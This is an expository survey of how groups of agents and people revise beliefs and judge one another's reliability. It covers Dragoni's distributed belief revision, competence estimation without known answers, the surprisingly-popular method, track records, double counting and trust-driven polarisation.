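- Quantity: the number of propositions that the agent believes, again as a difference between the two cases.
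- Reliability: the average of the five agents' estimates of the agent's reliability.

Communication always increased the quantity of beliefs, and incompetent agents gained more than competent ones. Communication also improved the quality of incompetent agents' beliefs and worsened that of competent agents', but average quality did not change. Dragoni and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of runs.

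One would expect these results if communication simply mixed the agents' beliefs. Suppose four agents have a competence of 0.9 and the fifth 0.4, for an average of 0.8. If exchange brought everyone to the average, the weak agent would gain 0.4 and each of the others would lose 0.1. Dragoni and colleagues make the same point in general terms, saying that when only a few agents are incompetent, those agents gain a lot and the others lose very little. They considered the outcome positive because the agents had acquired more beliefs without becoming less accurate on average.

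However, an average change of zero is disappointing by the standard of Condorcet's jury theorem. If the five agents in this example judged every proposition independently and took a majority vote, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, which is better than the best agent and far better than the average of 80%. So the agents' messages can contain enough information to make everyone more accurate, but on average the procedure did not improve accuracy.

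### The majority effect

All five agents came to rate one another as less reliable, as the update rule implies. Competent agents lost less reliability than incompetent ones when the group's average competence was above one half, and more when it was below. Dragoni and colleagues called this the majority effect, and explained that competent agents in the minority look unreliable to the rest of the group.

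A single question can produce the effect. Suppose five agents start with a reliability of 0.5, and three answer "yes" while two answer "no". Two faithful agents cannot give different answers, so any faithful agents must all be in the same group. There are eight possible sets of faithful agents from the "yes" group, including the empty set, and three non-empty sets from the "no" group. All eleven are equally likely. Each "yes" agent is faithful in four of them and each "no" agent in two, so their new reliabilities are 4/11 = 0.364 and 2/11 = 0.182. With a split of four to one, the reliability of the four falls only to 0.471, while that of the fifth falls to 0.059.

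This calculation does not use the true answer. If the four are right, the group has correctly identified its weakest member on this question, but if they are wrong, it has reduced its estimate of the only correct agent's reliability almost to zero. If that agent applies the same procedure to itself, it will also put its reliability at 0.059, because its correct answer differs from what the other four believe.

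In the 1992 model, Dragoni proposed judging an agent by whether it contradicted itself or what the judging agent had observed. Dragoni excluded contradictions with other agents' claims "in order not to punish competency". The model also treated observation as stronger evidence than anything heard from others. But the five agents in the 1996 experiment had no observations they could trust in this way, since each consulted the false database some of the time without knowing it. Conflicts between agents were then most of the evidence they had, and using them led to the penalty for competence that Dragoni had tried to avoid in 1992.

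The majority effect may also fade as the conversation continues. If the agents discuss enough propositions, every pair will contradict each other at least once. An agent that applies the rule to its full record is then left with six possible combinations, in which either one of the five agents is faithful or none is. If everyone started at 0.5, they all end at 1/6, so the best agent has the same rating as the worst. The agents could avoid this by starting each calculation from their latest ratings instead of the original ones, so that repeated contradictions would count. But then even a competent agent's rating would sink towards zero. Two agents that start at 0.5 and contradict each other ten times would each end at 1/12.

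### Liars and second-hand reports

The five agents were all honest. *Distributed Decision Support Systems Under Limited Degrees of Competence* (Dragoni, 1997) describes another experiment, based on a board game, in which agents could lie. Nine agents wander about looking for clues to fill the three slots of a detective case, and they sometimes misread a clue. When two agents meet, they exchange their current results, but they may lie to mislead each other's investigations. All nine revise their beliefs in the same way and rate the reliability of every agent, including themselves. The experiment varied the rules for revising beliefs and for communicating to see how the group performed, but the abstract gives no results.

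The update rule implies that a lie nobody contradicts does not lower the liar's reliability. A lie that contradicts a single honest agent lowers both agents equally, from 0.5 to 0.333. If two liars tell the same lie against one honest agent, five combinations of faithful and unfaithful agents are possible. Each liar is faithful in two of them and the honest agent in one, so the liars fall only to 2/5 = 0.4, while the honest agent falls to 1/5 = 0.2. This calculation treats the liars as independent sources, although they have agreed on their story. A liar can never use a run of true statements to rise above its starting reliability, which gives the group some protection.

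Dragoni and Puliti had already used a simulated game called CLUEDO in 1994, and had improved their model by repeatedly modifying, running and evaluating it. This is a sensible way to build a program, but it is a weak test because a procedure adjusted to suit one game may do worse in another. A liar in a board game also has fewer options than one who can study the procedure and look for its weaknesses.

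Agents can also create a false majority without lying. According to Tamargo and colleagues, agents in Dragoni's 1994 model take full responsibility for whatever they pass on and do not reveal where they heard it, so the listener records the speaker as the source. Suppose X makes a mistake and tells Y and Z, then all three tell W. If W rates every agent's reliability at 0.5, Dempster's rule gives the claim a credibility of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, although it rests on one agent's word and deserves only 0.5. If another agent then contradicts them, W lowers its ratings of X, Y and Z to 0.444 each and its rating of that agent to 0.111.

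Holding speakers responsible has some merit, since it penalises agents who repeat claims carelessly. But it breaks the assumption of independent evidence once agents start repeating one another. In the model that Tamargo and colleagues prefer, an agent passes on the name of its informant along with the claim. The receiver then records either the informant or the speaker, whichever is more credible. The model assumes that all the agents already share a fixed credibility ranking. It therefore preserves information about sources but does not learn how reliable they are, which Dragoni's agents were designed to do.

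### Central and distributed revision

These problems make it unclear whether the agents should revise their beliefs separately. A central program that received every original statement, labelled with its source, could carry out the same five steps once for the whole group. It would not count a repeated rumour as independent evidence. But it would be a single point of failure, and the majority effect would remain, because the update rule causes it, not the way the agents communicate.

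In 1997 Dragoni and colleagues compared a central system with a network whose members exchange opinions and each revise their own beliefs. They describe their findings as first results but do not say in the abstract which system did better. In a 2003 version, the members chose the group's common view by election, with no outside supervisor, and five experiments compared this arrangement with a central one.

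An election would give the 1996 group a way to combine its members' beliefs into a common view, which it lacked. But Condorcet's theorem requires voters to make independent errors, and voters who have spent a long time exchanging reports no longer do. The election may therefore mostly confirm the claims that were repeated most often. If the agents voted on each statement separately, they could also face the discursive dilemma. They could avoid it by voting on whole consistent sets of beliefs, but then there might be no majority for any one set.

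Dragoni and colleagues also proposed practical uses for the method. Dragoni, Giorgini and Nissan (2000), in *Distributed Belief revision as Applied Within a Descriptive Model of Jury Deliberations*, used it to describe how jurors change their minds when testimonies conflict. Jurors are a difficult case because, as noted earlier, their errors are not independent.

The method is better suited to sensors in a nuclear power plant. Dragoni and Giorgini (1998), in *Sensor data validation for nuclear power plants through Bayesian conditioning*, proposed a monitoring system that estimates each sensor's relative reliability. They thought it especially useful for devices in dangerous or inaccessible places, where an outside check is expensive. Sensor errors are not deliberate, and most sensors in a well-maintained plant work, so the majority effect should usually lower the estimated reliability of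 the faulty ones. But a fault that affects most of the sensors at once, such as a shared calibration error, would make the few correct sensors look faulty.

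## Can members tell who is reliable when nobody knows the right answers?

Members who err independently can often work out one another's competence without knowing any of the right answers. But they cannot tell from their votes alone whether the group as a whole tends to be right or wrong. Dragoni's agents learned less than this, because their update rule left out how often they had contradicted one another.

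### How agreement reveals competence

Suppose the members answer many yes-or-no questions, and we score each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1. The product of two members' votes on a question is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their competences are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, this happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Subtracting the probability that they disagree gives

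expected product of two votes = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

This formula does not include the true answers. The factor 2p − 1, which we can call a member's margin, is the share of questions the member gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The margin is 1 for an infallible member, 0 for one who answers by tossing a coin, and negative for an anti-reliable one.

Two members cannot get any further than the product of their margins. If they agree on 74% of questions, the product is 0.48, which fits competences of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 0.98 and 0.75. A third member adds two more products, so there are now three equations for three unknowns. With competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and therefore margins of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the members will find these rates in a long record:

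| Pair | How often they agree | Average product of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Members 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| Members 2 and 3 | 56% | 0.12 |

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) gives the solution. Multiplying the two products that involve member 1 and dividing by the one that does not cancels the other two margins and leaves the square of member 1's margin. Here that square is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so member 1's margin is 0.8 and their competence is 0.9. The same steps give margins of 0.6 and 0.2 for the others.

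All three members must know something about the answers. A member who guesses by tossing a coin agrees with each of the others half the time, so the products involving that member's margin are zero and can't be used to find the other two margins.

### The mirror image

A margin whose square is 0.64 can also be −0.8. A group with competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 has margins of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, and because the minus signs cancel when two margins are multiplied, each pair agrees exactly as often as in the table. Asking more questions would not distinguish this group from the one with competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Reversing every true answer while leaving the votes unchanged turns every competence p into 1 − p, so when "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true, any record of votes is equally probable from either group.

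The votes show how far each member is from chance and which members are on the same side, so the only thing left open is which side is usually right. Reversing every member's reliability at once would leave the pattern of agreement unchanged, but if only member 1 were usually wrong, it would usually disagree with the other two. The uncertainty about which side is right also underlies the majority effect in Dragoni's experiment.

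Researchers settle the sign by assumption, and their assumptions differ. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) assumes that each of three workers errs less than half the time. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), Parisi, Strino and colleagues suggest assuming that most members are better than random. Bonald and Combes require only that average competence exceeds one half.

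These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one member has a competence of 0.9 and two have 0.45. Average competence is 0.6, so the assumption about averages gives the correct solution. But most members are worse than random, so the assumption about most members gives the mirror image, in which the expert has a competence of 0.1 and the other two have 0.55.

A little outside knowledge works better than any of these assumptions. If the members know that "yes" is the true answer to 70% of the questions, someone with a competence of 0.9 will say "yes" 66% of the time and someone with a competence of 0.1 will say it 34% of the time. An outside check on a single question can also help a lot. The probability that all three members are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 in the original group and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008 in the mirror group. If the members thought the two cases equally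 likely and the check shows that all three were right, the odds that they are the original group become 54 to 1.

### Estimating competence from real records

Statisticians were working on this problem before Dragoni. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true entries. Their method also handles questions with more than two possible answers. It goes back and forth between judging the answers and judging the observers:

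1. Guess the true answers, for example by taking the majority's answer to each question.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the better observers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Each round makes the observed record more probable under the estimates, until no small change to them can improve the fit. Dawid and Skene call this "slow but sure". But as Parisi and colleagues point out, the procedure often stops at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the initial guess matters. Starting from the majority answers assumes that the majority is usually right. Starting from the opposite answers would reverse the estimates, with reliable members rated as unreliable and vice versa. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014)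 uses agreement rates to find a better starting point, but its guarantee for yes-or-no questions has the same limitation, ensuring only that the estimates are close either to the true competences p or to 1 − p.

Short records cause large errors. In the example above, members 2 and 3 should agree on 56 questions out of 100, but chance will often move that number by five or more. If they agree on 61, the formula puts member 1's competence at 0.80 instead of 0.9. If they agree on only 52, it gives a squared margin of 1.92, which is impossible because no margin can exceed 1. Bonald and Combes proved a lower limit on the number of questions that any method needs, and designed a method that nearly reaches it. If all the margins are half as large, the members need roughly sixteen times as many questions for equally precise estimates. Finding the right sign also takes more questions as average competence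 approaches one half.

Errors that are not independent do more damage, and a longer record does not fix it. Suppose member 1 has a competence of 0.6, member 2 secretly copies every answer from member 1, and member 3 works alone and has a competence of 0.9. Members 1 and 2 always agree, so their product is 1, and each has a product of 0.16 with member 3. The formula then gives members 1 and 2 each a squared margin of 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, which would make them infallible, and gives member 3 a competence of only 0.58. It would have overrated many of Dragoni's agents in the same way, because they repeated one another's claims without naming the source.

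With more than three members, copying shows in how often pairs agree. If all errors are independent, a single list of margins explains every pair's agreement rate. Parisi and colleagues use a standard technique from linear algebra to find the best-fitting list, then use it to rank and weight the members. They tested this on 100 simulated classifiers (programs that sort cases into two categories), each answering 600 questions with an accuracy between 0.3 and 0.8. The method ranked the best classifier first in at least 80% of runs and among the top five in over 99%. It did so even when a third of the classifiers belonged to a cartel that tried to steer the group towards false answers.

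A cartel's members agree with one another more than their accuracy can explain, so one margin per member can no longer account for how often every pair agrees. Parisi and colleagues show that their method gives the cartel no weight, given a long enough record, if the cartel's target answers are unrelated to the truth and the honest members' squared margins add up to more than the cartel's. A cartel member's margin here measures how closely that member follows the agreed target. In the simulations by Parisi and colleagues, a cartel of 20% of the members hardly affected the method but did affect a majority vote, and a large enough cartel defeated both.

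But even a small cartel can fool the method if the honest members are weak. The squared margins of 67 honest members with a competence of 0.6 add up to 67 × 0.2² = 2.68. Three conspirators who always give the agreed answer contribute 1 each, for a total of 3, so the method would identify them as the experts. If the honest members had a competence of 0.8, it would take 25 conspirators. The method therefore protects a group of fairly competent members much better than one that relies on its size to make up for low competence.

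### What known competences are worth

Once members know how likely each of them is to be right, they can do better than a simple majority. When votes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives a member who is right with probability p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. Bonald and Combes prove this and credit the result to work from the 1980s by Nitzan and Paroush and by Shapley and Grofman. The weights are logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

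In the group with competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The two weaker members have a combined weight of 1.79, so they can never outvote the strongest. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, while a simple majority is right 87.6% of the time. Here the best rule is to follow the best member, but in larger groups the others contribute too. With competences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the weighted vote is right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for the best member alone and 87% for a simple majority.

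A member with a competence of 0.1 gets a weight of −2.20, so its votes are as useful as those of a member with a competence of 0.9. But if the group of three gets the signs wrong by accepting the mirror image, it reverses every verdict and is right only 10% of the time.

### Agents that judge others by themselves

Phil Goetz wanted to know whether members of an online discussion group could become more accurate by listening to those with a history of being right. In 2010 Goetz described a simulation of people who judge one another's accuracy by how often they agree, without an estimate for the whole group.

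Each simulated person has a fixed competence, drawn from a bell curve centred on one half with a standard deviation of 0.15. In the first round, everyone answers a set of yes-or-no problems independently. After that, each person repeatedly does two things:

- Estimate everyone's accuracy as the share of their past and present answers that match the person's own current answers.
- Reconsider each problem by combining everyone's answers, weighted by those estimates, as if all opinions were independent, and adopt whichever answer comes out as more probable.

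At the start, every member agrees perfectly with themselves and therefore considers themselves infallible, so nobody would ever change their mind unless something were added. One of Goetz's additions is to reveal the true answer to one problem after each round.

Goetz reported that the people always split into two camps, which came to disagree about every problem. Neither camp was more accurate overall, because each was right about different things. Goetz told a reader that everyone converges on the truth if every competence is between one half and 1. Revealing the answers eventually merged the two camps.

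These results are weak evidence, because Goetz gave them in replies to comments, without figures. One reader pointed out an apparent error in the program, which divided by the number of problems instead of the number of answers it was comparing. Goetz withdrew another claim, about how revealed answers improve accuracy, after finding that it rested on a bug.

The split is still to be expected, given the mirror image. Members use their own answers as the standard, so they see people who usually disagree with them as anti-reliable and start to count those people's opinions as evidence for the opposite. Each camp does this to the other. When competences are centred on one half, nothing in the votes favours either camp. If all competences exceed one half, any two members agree more often than not over a long record, so nobody has a reason to reverse anyone else's answers. Revealing the correct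 answers gives everyone an outside check on who is reliable and who is anti-reliable.

But the mirror image does not explain why each camp contained both good and bad members. With enough problems, comparing first answers would have separated the competent people from the anti-reliable ones, even if nobody knew which group was which. Goetz's people lost this information because they kept comparing answers they had already changed to match their allies'.

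*Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* reports simulations in which groups of Bayesian agents polarise under a broad range of circumstances. Goetz, by contrast, thought that such groups would agree, since their accuracy could not average less than one half.

### What people infer from agreement

People also treat agreement as a sign of competence. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) asked when this inference is justified and whether people draw it even if they know nothing about the informants or the subject.

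For numerical questions, they argue that if every informant's estimates scatter around the true value, those of competent informants scatter less. Estimates that lie close together therefore suggest a competent group, and how far an informant's estimate is from the group's average is the best available guide to that informant's competence. In simulations of numerical estimates and of choices between several options, answers with more support were much more likely to be correct. Answers with more support also came from more competent informants, but this relation was weaker and sometimes very weak. For instance, if everyone is about equally competent, a person in the minority has probably just been unlucky.

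These simulations avoid the mirror image by assuming that every informant is unbiased and does at least as well as chance. They therefore support trusting agreement only where there is some reason to rule out a shared bias.

The six experiments had 1,197 participants in the United Kingdom. In the first, participants saw three or ten estimates on a scale from 1,000 to 2,000 and knew nothing else about the game or its players. On average, they rated the players' competence at 4.75 out of 7 when the estimates were close together and 3.52 when they were spread out. Their confidence in the answer they guessed from those estimates was 4.56 and 3.19, respectively.

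Another experiment presented the estimates as three experts' predictions of a share price. Some participants read that the experts had no stake in the share. Others read that all three had invested in it and would profit if people believed a particular price, which was the average of their predictions. Agreement raised perceived accuracy by 1.88 points when the experts had no stake and by 0.89 points when they did. For perceived competence, the increases were 1.63 and 0.82.

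So participants discounted suspicious agreement by about half. That discount seems too small, since the incentive would explain the agreement even if none of the experts knew anything about shares. In a similar experiment, three financial advisers each recommended one of three investments, and some participants read that all three advisers already owned the same investment. The discount was smaller still. Each step up in agreement, from being outvoted to full consensus, raised an adviser's perceived chance of being right by 12.3 percentage points without the conflict of interest and by 9.3 with it.

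Participants did not discount agreement when the players had talked at length before giving their estimates. They were even slightly more confident than when the players had worked separately. Pfänder and colleagues suggest that people may overlook how the players influenced each other, or may reasonably expect discussion to improve the answers. Either way, a liar who persuades two honest colleagues in private would benefit from the agreement that follows.

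### Surprisingly popular answers

The methods based on agreement rates need many questions, and a majority vote on a single question fails if most people share a misconception. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way round both problems in *Nature* in 2017. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The group then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

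Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this tend to expect most others to get it wrong. People who say yes have less reason to expect disagreement, so "no" gets more votes than the group predicted.

A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures and starts out considering both cases equally likely. By Bayes' rule, those who say yes put the probability that it is the capital at 0.6, so they expect a "yes" share of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78%. Those who say no put the probability at 0.2 and expect 66%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% of people say yes, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 = 73.2%.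 "Yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more, so the group correctly chooses "no" even though 60% of its members said yes.

The result does not depend on these numbers. Everyone's prediction lies between the share of votes "yes" gets when it is true and the share it gets when it is false, so the average prediction does too. Since "yes" gets more votes when it is true, the average prediction is too low when "yes" is true and too high when it is false. The votes alone cannot distinguish a group from its mirror image, but the predictions add what members know about how votes depend on the truth.

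The method therefore requires respondents to share a correct picture of how people would vote in each case, reason well about it, and answer honestly. It also requires enough respondents for stable vote shares, and at least some of them must have real information. If nobody knows anything about the question, the votes will not depend on the truth, so neither answer will be surprisingly popular except by chance.

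Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested it on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were malignant, and professionals' and laypeople's estimates of art prices. Overall, it made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote, so most of the errors remained.

Dishonest members can manipulate the result through their predictions. In a group of 100 people with the numbers above, 60 say yes. Suppose 17 of these 60 want "yes" to win and, without changing their votes, predict that nobody will say yes. The average prediction drops from 73.2% to 59.9%, just below the actual 60%, so "yes" becomes the surprisingly popular answer.

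### The limits of track records

When true answers eventually come to light, members can count how often each of them has been right. This record is an outside check and removes the mirror image, but it can mislead a group that relies on it too early. If every member has a competence of only 0.6, about one in six will still get at least eight of the first ten questions right, so a group of twenty will have about three members who look like experts.

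Huang's *Track Records* uses a simulation to study what happens when everyone follows the members with the best records. Simulated scientists try to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. In every round, each tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They also average the opinions of colleagues whose past predictions of the tosses have been best. All records are public and correct.

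These communities ended up with less accurate beliefs than scientists who ignored one another's opinions, and they were much worse at recognising which members were the most accurate. Scientists who had been lucky early on attracted followers, and their mistakes spread. Everyone then held similar opinions and made similar predictions, so longer records no longer helped to identify the better scientists.

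When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, their accuracy improved greatly. It improved less when half of them consulted colleagues at random, because they also listened to people with poor records. Huang doubts that real communities can always wait, since experiments are expensive and predictions on some subjects are rare. Huang also notes that records can be unfair, because a top scientist who works only on very hard problems may have a worse record than a mediocre one who works on easier problems.

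Records of agreement have the same weakness. If members adjust their answers to match those of well-regarded colleagues, their errors stop being independent, and agreement measures influence as well as competence. A group can avoid this by having members write down their answers before they talk and estimating competence only from those answers.

### Can a member discover its own unreliability?

A member can apply the same formula to itself, because its own votes are part of the record. It should compare its votes only with other members' votes, because it always agrees with itself. That self-agreement made Goetz's people so sure of their own accuracy. What a member can learn about its own reliability depends on how it is unreliable.

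A member who knows nothing can discover this without assuming anything about the rest of the group. The evidence is that it agrees with each of the others about half the time, while at least two of them agree or disagree with each other more often than chance would explain. Its margin must then be zero, and because zero has no sign, there is no ambiguity about whether the margin is positive or negative. The member should give its own opinion no weight.

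An anti-reliable member can find out less. Suppose three members have competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The third agrees with the other two only 34% and 38% of the time, while they agree with each other 74% of the time. From these rates, it can calculate that its competence is either 0.3 or 0.7. If it is 0.7, the others have competences of 0.1 and 0.2. If the third member has good reason to think that average competence exceeds one half, it can rule out 0.7 and reverse its own judgements. Otherwise, it needs an outside check to tell which is right.

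A member can even notice a mistake on a single question by comparing predictions of other people's votes with the actual votes. In the Philadelphia example, people who say yes expect 78% to agree with them. If they see that only 60% do, and know that 60% is the share to expect if Philadelphia is not the capital, they can conclude that they were wrong. However, people seldom know what share to expect outside an invented example.

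Errors are hardest for a member to discover when the other members share them. Jurors who believe the same lying witness agree with one another, so they all seem competent to each other and to themselves.

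## When does communication split a group or make it confidently wrong?

Communication can mislead a group even if every member is honest and wants only the truth. Members become overconfident when they count the same evidence more than once, and they can split into lasting camps when they trust only people who already agree with them. They can also talk one another out of a good option too early.

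### Counting the same evidence twice

Dragoni's agents treated repeated claims as independent evidence because speakers did not name their sources. This mistake, called double counting, can make a listener almost certain from one weak observation. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and one person makes an observation that points to the right answer 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an observation in favour of the claim multiplies the claim's odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which makes it 70% probable. If ten people repeat the observation and the listener counts it ten times, the odds become about 4,800 to 1. Because the observation is wrong 30% of the time, the listener will be almost certain of a falsehood in three cases out of ten.

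Double counting can happen even when nobody passes on a rumour. Suppose ten people each make one such observation and take turns announcing how probable they think the claim is. Each person combines their own observation with all the earlier announcements, as if these were independent. But the second person's announcement already includes the first person's observation, and the third person's includes both of theirs. In the tenth person's total, the first observation counts 256 times, the second 128 times, and the last two once each.

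If the first two observations are misleading, which happens 9% of the time, the tenth person will be practically certain of the wrong answer even if the next eight observations all point to the truth. The two early mistakes get a total weight of 384, against 128 for the eight correct observations. Someone who counted each observation once would favour the truth by about 160 to 1.

Simpler ways of combining opinions have the same fault. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* discusses the repeated averaging described earlier and a similar model in which people repeatedly adopt the majority opinion among their neighbours. People in both models double count and give too much weight to anyone with many contacts. In two experiments that Zollman cites, real groups' estimates also leaned towards the first guesses of their best-connected members.

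### Trusting sources that agree

A member who cannot check a source's record may judge the source by what it says. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You may become very slightly more inclined to believe it, but you will also think less of the speaker. This is called belief-based trust updating: listeners trust a source more when it says what they already believe and less when it contradicts them. Hahn and colleagues cite experiments in which people do this.

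The best-known formal version comes from Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University. Let b be the listener's belief that a claim is true and t the listener's trust in a source, meaning the probability that what the source says is correct. If the source affirms the claim, then

new b = tb / (tb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

The listener is also unsure how reliable the source is, so it gives every possible reliability x some probability. When the source affirms the claim, the listener multiplies the probability of each x by xb + (1 − x)(1 − b) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The listener's new trust in the source is the average of x under these updated probabilities. When the source denies the claim, b and 1 − b swap places in both formulas.

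Suppose a listener is 99% sure of a claim and starts with a trust of two thirds in a source, with higher reliabilities more probable than lower ones. The source then denies the claim three times. The last column shows what the listener would believe after a single calculation that covered the claim and the source's reliability together:

| | Belief in the claim | Trust in the source | Belief from a joint calculation |
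|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.990 | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| After one denial | 0.980 | 0.505 | 0.980 |
| After two denials | 0.980 | 0.406 | 0.971 |
| After three denials | 0.986 | 0.339 | 0.961 |

The third denial makes the listener more confident of the claim. The listener's trust has fallen below one half by then, so they think the source is more likely to be wrong than right and take its denial as evidence for the claim. Two people with opposite beliefs can therefore hear the same witness and end up disagreeing more. Goetz's simulated people split into two camps in a similar way.

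The joint calculation never has this effect, because it preserves the link between the two questions, which is that if the claim is false, the source has been right all along. In that calculation, each further denial makes the listener less sure, and 98 in a row bring the odds down to even. Olsson's listener forgets the link after every message. The initial opinion lowers the listener's trust in the source, and the low trust then makes the listener discount the source's denials, so in effect the listener counts the same opinion again and again.

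### Simulations with and without communication

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) tested the rule in groups of 50 agents who were trying to find out whether a claim was true. The claim was true in every run. At each of 50 steps, an agent had a 10% chance of making an observation. An agent more than 80% sure of an answer also had a 25% chance of telling its neighbours. Some agents updated their trust in every source, while others always assumed that a source was right 66% of the time. Each communicating agent was compared with one that received the same observations but did not communicate. Each setting was run 100 times.

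When observations were right 66% of the time, the communicating agents who updated their trust were ahead after about 20 steps, followed by communicating agents with fixed trust, silent agents who updated their trust, and silent agents with fixed trust. The communicating agents with fixed trust later took the lead because some of the communicating groups that updated their trust had split permanently. Von Sydow and colleagues expect the silent agents to eventually overtake both kinds of communicating agents. They did not run the simulation long enough to see this, but a silent agent with fixed trust will certainly reach the truth if its observations are right more often than not.

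When observations were right 80% or 90% of the time, hardly any groups split, and trust updating only helped communicating agents reach the truth sooner. All four kinds of agent drifted towards the false answer when observations were right only 33% of the time. Olsson's rule allows for anti-reliable sources, but it did not help agents recognise that their own observations were anti-reliable.

The groups that split had collected more than enough evidence for anyone who saw all of it to know the answer. Fifty agents make about 250 observations in 50 steps, and if each has a 66% chance of being right, the chance that most are wrong is less than one in a million. But the agents shared their conclusions instead of their observations, and each listener counted every announcement as new, independent evidence.

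In the 2024 study, Hahn and colleagues varied the size of the group (30, 60 or 90 agents) and the quality of the observations. They counted a group as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was equally sure that it was false. The results followed this pattern:

| | Silent agents | Communicating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trust | No polarised groups | Some polarised groups |
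| Updated trust | Some polarised groups | The most polarised groups |

Trust updating and communication each polarised groups, and their combined effect could be greater than the sum of their separate effects. Larger networks also polarised more often, even though each agent had the same number of neighbours as in smaller networks.

Agents with fixed trust can polarise even though they never learn to distrust anyone, partly because they can hear from each other more often than they make observations. Two neighbours who have both had unlucky observations may hear from each other about once every four steps, but make a new observation only once every ten. They can therefore reassure each other faster than new observations correct them. Consistent with this, agents with fixed trust polarised somewhat less when the network had fewer tight clusters of mutual neighbours. Clustering made no real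 difference to agents who updated their trust, perhaps because they can dismiss contrary reports without support from their neighbours.

The complete absence of polarisation among silent agents with fixed trust is weaker evidence than it looks, because such an agent makes only about five observations in the whole run and needs at least 11 more on one side than on the other to become 99.9% sure. But Hahn and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the largest gap between neighbouring beliefs in a group, which does not require extreme beliefs. The main effects also remained when agents observed more and talked less.

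Trust updating made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Communication improved accuracy when observations were good and reduced it when they were poor. This may be because an agent with fixed trust begins to speak once it has three more observations on one side than on the other, however reliable those observations are. It takes this lead to mean an 88% chance of being right. If observations are right 75% of the time, the actual chance is 96%, so its neighbours do well to listen. If they are right only 55% of the time, the actual chance is 65%, and the agent spreads an opinion that deserves far less confidence than it has.

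*Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* suggests instead that such agents fail to respond to higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has judged the other evidence. An agent should suspect its own reasoning when several sources it regards as independent all disagree with it.

### How unrelated opinions become linked

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about unrelated ones too. A shared ideology may explain some of these patterns, but *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) shows that distrust of people with different beliefs can produce them without any ideology.

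Their agents face a two-armed bandit problem. Doctors, for example, must choose between pill A, which everyone knows works half the time, and pill B, which works slightly more or slightly less often. B is in fact better. In each round, doctors who think B is probably better give it to a fixed number of patients and report the results to everyone. The others prescribe A and learn nothing new from their own patients. Each doctor faces two such problems at once, about unrelated pills.

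A doctor's two beliefs are the coordinates of a point in a square, and the distance d between two doctors is the straight-line distance between their points. When one doctor reports evidence E, another believes that E really occurred with probability

P_f(E) = 1 − d × m × (1 − P_i(E))

or zero if this is negative. P_i(E) is the probability the listener gave to E beforehand, and m is the strength of mistrust. The listener then uses Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, which averages the belief appropriate if E occurred and the belief appropriate if it did not, weighted by how probable each is.

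With these two steps combined, the listener changes their belief by 1 − md times as much as they would with full trust, unless the formula reaches its lower limit of zero. If m is 2 and the doctors are 0.2 apart, a report that should raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it only to 0.56. At a distance of 0.5, the report has no effect. Beyond that, listeners move in the opposite direction in one version of the model and ignore the report in another.

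Now let m be 1, and suppose Ann is certain that the new pill is better in both problems. Ben and Cat are undecided about the second problem, with beliefs of 0.5. On the first, Ben's belief is 0.1 and Cat's is 0.9. Cat's beliefs are 0.51 away from Ann's, so Ann's results on the second pill move Cat about half as far as they should. Ben's beliefs are 1.03 away, so Ben learns nothing from those results. Cat will therefore tend to agree with Ann about the second pill and Ben may not, although the two pills have nothing in common.

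Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. With weak mistrust, most groups agreed on the truth in both problems. With stronger mistrust, groups almost always polarised, and the two beliefs were more strongly correlated than when doctors judged trust separately for each problem. The correlation was highest at intermediate mistrust. When mistrust was very strong, groups could split into four camps, one for each combination of answers. The share of true beliefs fell as mistrust grew, mainly because the camp with the false belief got larger.

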